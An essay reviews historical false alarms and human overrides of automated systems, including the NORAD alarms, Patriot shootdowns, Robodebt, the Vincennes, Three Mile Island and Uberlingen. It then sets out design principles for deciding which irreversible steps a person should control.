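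Ten fighters had nevertheless taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and so had the airborne command post, from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard. Brown admitted that people had made mistakes and said his department was reviewing the rules for launching both kinds of aircraft.

#### Disputed details

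How NORAD judged the warning is less clear than Brown's report suggests. The National Security Archive's introduction to a later set of declassified documents stated that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack "was underway". If so, the centre with the fullest data was wrong for longer than anyone else. But the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The two statements are so similar that one may be a misreading of the record behind the other. The Foundation's version fits better with what followed, because a confident finding of attack should have triggered a conference call with the president, and none took place.

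Accounts also conflict on whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that both forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear forces. He wrote within two weeks of the incident and had access to the commands involved, but he was also defending his department's performance and ended his report with reassuring points to make to Congress, the press and allies.

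The best-known account of the incident may partly describe a different night. It comes from Robert Gates, later a defence secretary, who recounted what Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him. In this account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report the launch of about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

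Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because that false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The June displays also jumped from 2 missiles to 200 and then to 2,020, and Odom monitored the conference call. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two incidents, so the detail that the president was a minute from being woken is weak evidence about either incident.

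Odom received an early call on 3 October 1979 about what proved to be a false alarm. He told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that a West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" a submarine missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a call that included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered doing so, but Hart and Goldwater list the incident only as a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

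#### A fix that did not hold

Brown told Carter that a new rule had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported in a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the precise fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

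Test data entered the live system twice more in March 1980, according to the Defense Department's *NORAD Events* (1980). On 5 March, during a check of a new radar, the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where staff immediately recognised the error. The next day, test data entered the system again during a satellite test. The rule had closed one route by which test data could reach the displays, but officers still had to check the sensors to catch false alarms that arrived by other routes.

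### The failed chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 came from communications equipment, not from the sensors that detected missiles. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to confirm that the lines were open. The message used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so each command post could receive a different number at a different time. NORAD's own display took its data by another route and showed no missiles, so its officers could not see what the other command posts were seeing.

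The fault had caused a brief false warning on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig reconstructed the night of 3 June from several declassified accounts. He took most of the times from a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The table follows his reconstruction and uses Washington time.

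| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that pose no threat, then clears within seconds |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports "all clear": no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | With SAC's display clear, crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
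| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
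| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The sources disagree about the order of some events. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC telephoned NORAD before sending the crews out, and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. They also write that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, as part of a reaction already under way.

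#### Why nobody believed the data

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They told investigators for Hart and Goldwater that they had relied on three observations:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

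The sensor readings were the strongest evidence, because they reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through the faulty equipment. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum to Carter, Brown explained that the same boards displayed both the sensor readings and the computer's output. An officer could therefore see the contradiction without asking anyone. Brown wrote that this was why the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

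The other two observations worked only because the fault imitated an attack poorly. The chip produced random 2s, whereas the November simulation was realistic and the displays at different centres agreed. An officer trained to look for odd patterns and mismatched screens would have caught the chip fault but might have believed the simulation.

SAC's crews started their engines anyway, under the standing rule that even a doubtful warning justified that precaution. Hart and Goldwater defended the step as prudent and concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war.

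#### Escalating an alarm that everyone disbelieved

The decision at 02:49 is harder to explain. By then everyone on the call thought the data were false, and NORAD had said so nine minutes earlier. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless moved to a higher level of alert, which triggered the launch of an aircraft in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater report that he did it to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for holding even the first conference, let alone the second.

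Both accounts suggest that the procedure gave the officers ways to escalate but no easy way to stop. Podvig suggests that a checklist option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. The officers had reached that judgement, but had no recognised step for acting on it and apparently did not feel able to invent one. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees nothing. These officers had sensor data showing no attack, and they still gave considerable weight to a display of random numbers. He adds that the effect could be worse with a polished AI-generated assessment.

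Hart and Goldwater also had the opposite worry about the checklists. In a real attack, officers would be under too much pressure to improvise, so they would need prepared steps. But no list can cover every fault, and the senators left open whether training gave officers the right balance between checklist and judgement. They noticed confusion after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data.

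#### The second alarm and the four fixes

After the 3 June error, engineers installed software to catch a repeat. NORAD also returned its computers to that night's configuration, hoping to make the fault reappear. It reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 6, or the figure of 9,000 on 28 May.

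SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon's conference lasted only about two minutes and was not escalated, and the president's airborne command post did not move, according to Odom's White House memorandum to Brzezinski that day. SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false display, about 13 minutes after the conference ended. Podvig finds this hard to justify because everyone already knew the system was producing errors.

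Hart and Goldwater describe four main changes. NORAD added programs that traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. It installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. It changed the routine test message to report only the state of the lines, with no missile counts, and any message that did contain them now set off an alert at NORAD. SAC's duty officer was instructed to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

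The new message format is the most robust of these against the fault that occurred, because it removed the zeros that the chip had been corrupting. SAC's new instruction covers a much wider range of faults, including a repeat of the November simulation, because it requires the officer to consult evidence that has not passed through NORAD's computers. But according to *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD reported at least medium confidence in an attack or the direct data showed one. If a real attack disabled the sensors or the lines first, the bombers would lose some of the few minutes they had.

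The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks that officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also criticised the habit of blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, because it let officials avoid asking why one small failure could look like an attack. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with their own. A US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

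### Apollo 11 and the alarm with a rule

Unlike the officers of June 1980, the controllers of Apollo 11 had a rule for when they could carry on despite an alarm. On 20 July 1969, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended towards the Moon, their guidance computer displayed the code 1202, which meant that it had more work than it could complete in time. The overload was real, so this was not strictly a false alarm, but the controllers had to decide whether it was a reason to abandon the landing.

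The team had got a similar decision wrong in a simulation about two weeks earlier. The trainers triggered a related alarm, and Steve Bales, the guidance controller, called for an abort. Afterwards the trainers told the team that the abort had been unnecessary because the spacecraft was still navigating and steering properly. Gene Kranz, the flight director, had Bales's team work out a response to every such alarm. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales from a back room, wrote the responses on a sheet that he kept at his desk.

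When the real alarm came, Garman recognised the code as one under which the landing could continue, as long as it did not keep recurring and nothing else was wrong. The computer was built to restart when overloaded, keep its essential tasks and drop the rest. The controllers could also compare its figures with tracking data from Earth. Bales gave the go-ahead within seconds, and gave it again after each of the several alarms that followed.

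Without the failed simulation, Bales might well have called for an abort again, which would have ended the landing attempt and forced the crew into a dangerous manoeuvre close to the Moon. The rule also kept the abort available, because it specified the conditions that would change the decision to continue.

### Two disputed cases: Arkhipov and the Norwegian rocket

Vasili Arkhipov is often named alongside Petrov, but he resisted a person rather than a machine. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, US ships were hunting a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. According to Sweeney, the captain became convinced that war had broken out, but Arkhipov, one of three officers who had to agree to a launch, refused.

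Survivors' accounts conflict. Vadim Orlov, who served aboard, said the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before his fellow officers calmed him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave the order. Accounts also differ on whether the dangerous moment came underwater or after the boat had surfaced, and on whether Arkhipov held a formal veto or only had enough standing to persuade the captain. If Arkhipov did prevent a launch, he probably prevented the loss of American warships to a nuclear weapon in the middle of the crisis. Holding fire allowed the crew to surface and find out whether there was a war before using the weapon.

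In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the Russian office that received the notice did not pass it on to the radar crews. Russia went on high alert, according to Sweeney, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts count this among the most dangerous moments since the Cold War. Others doubt that Yeltsin faced a real decision, because there was only one rocket and tracking soon showed that it was not heading for Russia.

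### What made refusal possible

In the American false alarms, officers could reject NORAD's warnings mainly because they received satellite and radar data by a separate path and knew those sensors were working. Petrov had much less evidence, which is one reason his decision took more nerve and is less useful as a model. Designers can't count on every operator having his instinct, but they can give every operator a second source of data.

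Knowing how the system fails also helped, but only with the kinds of failure that people had thought about. Garman's sheet worked because the trainers had already shown the team a similar alarm. Petrov knew that five missiles would be a strange way to start a war. The officers of June 1980 knew what an attack should look like and saw that random numbers didn't match it. The same knowledge would have misled them in November 1979, when the false data looked like a real attack.

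In every case, the people involved could also delay the irreversible step. The bomber crews could start their engines and shut them down again. Bales could call for an abort a minute later if the alarm kept returning. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, Petrov's superiors could have waited for the first explosion and still retaliated. Refusing is much easier when it leaves the other choice open, which it does not for an officer whose forces must launch within minutes or lose their missiles.

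None of these missile cases can show how well the same people would recognise a real attack. No attack came in any of them, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time.

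## Alerts that nobody refused, and overrides that caused harm

Petrov and the American officers of June 1980 are well known for doubting machines that turned out to be wrong. Official investigators have also closely examined cases in which people acted on a false alarm, misread correct data, or overrode a machine that was protecting them. Two Patriot shootdowns, a US warship's destruction of an airliner and a mid-air collision killed 364 people in total.

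### Patriot, 2003: about a minute to decide

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its role was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

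The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

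The friend-or-foe check failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Their screen showed the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide what to do.

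The crew fired. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quotes a US Central Command report that also found they had followed procedure. It describes the operators as newly trained, while the British inquiry called them fully trained, and both can be true if they had finished the course but never seen a false track in combat.

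#### The second shootdown

Eleven days later, Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, but no missile could launch while the launchers were on standby.

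Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F-18.

The commanders had improvised an approval step by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire unless someone made them ready. Once the launchers were ready, the system would fire unless someone stopped it. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not destroying the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considers a clear case of hindsight bias.

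#### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack. In this war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because real targets were so rare, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, even though it mistakenly engaged only about one in 20,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

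Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. It went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew that shot down the Tornado had causal power but very little epistemic access.

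Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and failed to persuade it, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board agree with him about trust. People disagree more about how much to expect of the crews. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general who requested the Army Research Laboratory's review was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and had asked Hawley's organisation how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is unreasonable to rely on it.

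The same trust also led to correct decisions. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. This did no harm because no more missiles came.

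### Robodebt: years to decide, and nobody checking

Australian officials had more than four years, compared with the Patriot crews' minute, to notice that the Robodebt scheme was charging welfare recipients for debts they might not owe. The scheme compared the income recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and a mismatch served as the alert.

The Royal Commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the system turned a mismatch into a debt. If the recipient did not explain the mismatch, or simply agreed that the employer's total was correct, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

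Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The employer reported $13,000 for the year. The system averaged this over 26 fortnights and treated the person as having hidden $500 in every fortnight of unemployment. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the calculation was unlawful as well as wrong.

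Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

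Silence therefore counted as confirmation, and the department had reason to expect many people not to respond, since only about 40% had made contact in its 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that phase.

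A human in the loop would have been only part of the answer to Robodebt, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* takes the need for one to be the Commission's basic message. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still raised debts from the tax data if nobody replied. An officer who applies the averaging rule makes the same error as a computer that does. The older process was better because officers had to obtain evidence that could show the alert was false.

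Some people did object. The social services department's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, described the errors to the minister in December 2016. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the government, said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. None of the objectors could stop the scheme. The government gave up relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two recipients took it to the Federal Court.

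The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route for people to seek review, publishing the rules so outside experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff and respond to what they report. It did not recommend that an officer approve every automated decision.

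### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft. Aegis accurately recorded the aircraft's flight, but the crew reported something different.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the code probably came from another aircraft still at the airport. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. As it approached, one of the ship's crew called out that it was descending, which suggested an attack. The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed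 continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it.

Fogarty's team thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led people to distort the data without realising it. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide after first learning of a possible threat. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody could be sure how much the false report of a descent had affected the decision, and Rogers might have fired without it.

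The frigate USS Sides, less than 20 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat. By his later account, he noticed that it was climbing and slow, that it was not using a fighter's radar, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way. These reasons would have held even if the aircraft had been an F-14, so Carlson did not need to decide whether it was one, the question that the Vincennes's crew got wrong.

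The comparison is partly fair. Carlson looked at several signs that could have contradicted the first identification, while Rogers's crew mostly heard information that confirmed theirs. But Carlson was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Rogers also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the same waters, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence.

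Calling the machine "right" needs some qualification, because Aegis had the correct altitude but did not show it on its large displays. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare successive readings on a small screen, and a crew under fire can easily misread a number when the design makes it hard to find. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents, includes the Vincennes among its four cases.

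### Three Mile Island and Überlingen: the override did the harm

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. Within minutes the operators shut off one pump and reduced the flow from the other to a trickle. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

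The operators acted as they did because a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Their training had stressed that they must never let it fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Normally a high level there meant plenty of water in the reactor. But with the valve open, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor emptied. No instrument showed the water level in the core. The control panel light that suggested the valve had closed showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Workers took more than two hours to block the leak.

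The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. It also criticised the operators' training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each carried a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft but can only advise the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems communicate, so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

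A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the DHL jet's system instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The DHL crew also descended, as their system had instructed. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the systems' instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

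The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. He did not know what instructions the pilots had received from their collision-avoidance systems. Germany's accident investigators listed his late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes. They also found that international rules on conflicts between the controller and the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. Pilots now have to follow the collision-avoidance system, a rule the Tupolev crew did not clearly have in 2002.

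### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these cases, and the nuclear false alarms, by whether the machine was right and whether people followed it.

| | People followed the machine | People did not follow the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine was right** | Patriot crews facing nine Iraqi missiles; the DHL crew at Überlingen | Three Mile Island; the Tupolev crew at Überlingen; the Vincennes |
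| **The machine was wrong** | Patriot and the two friendly aircraft; Robodebt | Petrov; the American officers of November 1979 and June 1980 |

Some cases do not fit these categories neatly. The Vincennes crew did not knowingly reject what Aegis showed. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode the emergency cooling, which was working correctly, because they believed a misleading indicator light for a valve. The DHL crew followed correct advice but died because the other crew did not follow the advice it was given.

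The quality of the evidence behind an override is a better guide to whether it was good than whether people had a reason for it, because the operators at Three Mile Island and the Tupolev's crew both had reasons. A second source helps only if it is good enough at that moment to outweigh the first. In the American false alarms, officers checked sensors that could detect a launch directly, and they knew those sensors were working. The operators at Three Mile Island checked a working gauge that no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor. The Tupolev's crew relied on a controller with his own radar, an independent source, but his data was older than the collision-avoidance system's and he had the other aircraft's position wrong.

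People also need stronger evidence to switch off a protection than to delay an attack. Leaving the pumps on at Three Mile Island risked losing control of the pressure and damaging equipment, but cutting the flow risked a larger loss, damage to the core. Under the rule that compares the two losses, the operators should have kept cooling unless they were very confident that the reactor had enough water. They cut the flow because they feared losing control of the pressure, a danger their training had emphasised.

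At Überlingen, the override also disrupted a plan that required both crews to comply. The DHL jet descended on an instruction from its collision-avoidance system, which was coordinated with an instruction for the Tupolev to climb. Either crew could have avoided the collision alone if the other had flown level, but because the Tupolev descended too, the DHL crew's correct response contributed to the danger. An officer who doubts a missile warning and waits does not create this problem.

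Petrov's case fits these distinctions less well because he had little independent evidence. His decision counts as a good override because the alarm turned out to be false.

### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

These cases are famous because of how they ended, and similar decisions with milder endings are much less well known. Counting the cases in each cell therefore doesn't show that people do about as much harm as good when they reject a machine's output.

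In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio made the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not pass the warning on to the plants in time.

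Überlingen also had a precursor. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The pilots saw each other in time to swerve, but about 100 people were injured. The Davis-Besse operators and the Japanese crew did much the same thing as those at Three Mile Island and Überlingen, yet anyone who judges a decision by its result would rate the first two far higher.

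Published cases can badly misrepresent how often overrides are right. If 90% of overrides are right, but a harmful override is 50 times as likely to lead to a public investigation, only about 15% of investigated overrides will look right (the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 50). If newspapers instead reported only the narrow escapes, nearly all overrides would look right, even though the true rate would still be 90%.

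Selection bias is even more severe for missile warning. If officers had followed a false alarm to a launch, they might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to write the official report. The surviving record therefore consists of alarms that people stopped, however often they came close to launching.

Calculating a success rate also requires counting occasions that nobody records. For Patriot, these include every false track that a crew noticed and declined to fire at, and every real missile that they hesitated over. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991 but gives no count. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. Without knowing how many of those observations produced a false track and what the crews did each time, nobody can tell whether the two shootdowns were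 rare lapses by crews who usually caught the system's errors or the normal result of such errors.

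## Choosing which step a person should control

Nobody knows how often overrides are right overall, so a designer has to decide how much control a person should have over each action. An automated system at a gas plant might sensibly sound the evacuation alarm on its own, give an operator a short time to cancel a valve closure, and require two people to agree before it releases extinguishing gas into a room.

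The designer can reach these decisions by taking six steps in order:

1. List every action that the system can trigger.
2. Mark the actions that nobody can undo.
3. Compare the time available for each action with the time a person needs.
4. Ask what the person could know that the machine does not.
5. Set the default on silence, meaning what the system does if the person does nothing in the time allowed.
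6. Decide who may start the action and who may only stop it.

### Finding the first irreversible step

The list of actions should include what each action triggers, because a person can control a step without controlling what follows from it. For example, in June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer moved a conference call to a higher level, and an aircraft took off in the Pacific. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready", and one of them fired.

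The list of steps grows quickly when software, such as an AI agent, can act through many tools. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate a program's permission to read data from its permissions to draw inferences, use tools and take actions. They also distinguish between recommendation, decision and execution. A designer who lists only an agent's recommendations could overlook a tool that lets the agent carry them out.

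An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier situation, with tolerable expense and effort, before the action does serious harm. This depends on timing and on who is affected. A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment and release it an hour later, but it may never recover money that has reached a thief. Holding the payment is therefore reversible for the bank, though it may not be for a customer who loses a house because the deposit arrived late.

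The main principle is to automate reversible precautions and have a person decide whether to take the first irreversible step. Even a small chance that an event is real justifies a precaution that does little harm if the alarm is false. Before a step that could do serious harm and can't be undone, it is worth waiting for the evidence a person might bring. Precautions can also create time to wait. For example, when a plant isolates a leaking section, its operators have longer to decide about the rest.

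This principle has limits because a precaution can alarm an adversary. If Soviet officers had seen American bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980, they might have raised their own readiness, and American officers might then have taken that as evidence of an attack. Both sides would have taken only reversible steps, but each would have made the other's next step more likely.

Precautions can also constrain or mislead people who make decisions later. Aircraft that take off on a false alarm burn fuel and have to land, perhaps when a real attack begins. A unit that shuts down may deprive the next unit of steam, forcing that unit's operators to shut it down too. Someone who joins a conference call late and hears that crews have boarded their aircraft may assume that a better-informed person believes the warning, when the crews were only following a standing rule. A designer can reduce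 these effects by giving each precaution an expiry time and telling everyone who sees it what triggered it.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If gas reaches a furnace while the operator is still checking, the plant may explode. The designer then has to compare the irreversible outcomes of acting and of waiting, and the time available largely determines whether a person can take part in the decision.

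### Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

A person has less time than the event allows, because the machine takes time to carry out a decision. Suppose leaking gas would reach a furnace in four minutes and the valve takes one minute to close, so the operator has three minutes. If they need 20 seconds to notice the alert, 70 to check a camera and a second detector, 20 to decide and 10 to press the button, they finish in two minutes, with one minute left.

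But two minutes may be the average. If one response in five takes more than three minutes, because the operator is on the phone or dealing with another alarm, the system will apply its default for silence in one real leak in five before the operator responds. The designer should therefore plan for slow responses rather than average ones.

Nuclear engineers have turned this comparison into rules about when a plant's design may rely on its operators. The "grace period" is how long a plant stays safe without any action by its staff. A common rule in Europe is that the design must not depend on any action in the control room during the first 30 minutes of an accident. Some designs extend this to an hour for work elsewhere in the plant, because somebody has to walk there. Equipment must do anything more urgent automatically. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, calculates the time by starting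 with a period for diagnosis and adding time for each control the operator has to work.

The rules allow operators half an hour because diagnosing a problem can take much longer than acting on it, as it did at Three Mile Island.

The rules limit what a design may require of operators but don't restrict what operators may do. A grace period protects a plant when operators respond too slowly, but not when they act quickly on a wrong diagnosis, as operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut the cooling.

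### What the person knows and what happens on silence

A person needs independent evidence to catch faulty data, so the designer should be able to say what extra information the person would have and how it would arrive in time. At the gas plant, it might be that a contractor is testing the detectors with bottled gas that morning. In Russia in 1995, it was Norway's notice of its rocket launch, which never reached the radar crews.

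Once designers have identified the information, they should ask whether the machine could have it too. If the plant keeps its testing schedule on a computer, the alarm software can check the schedule faster than the operator. A person is most useful for information that no sensor supplies, circumstances that nobody foresaw, and judgements about whose losses matter most.

The rule for comparing the two losses also determines what the system should do by default if the person doesn't respond. The system should follow that default even if the person never received the request, because a fire that triggers an alert can also cut the line to the control room.

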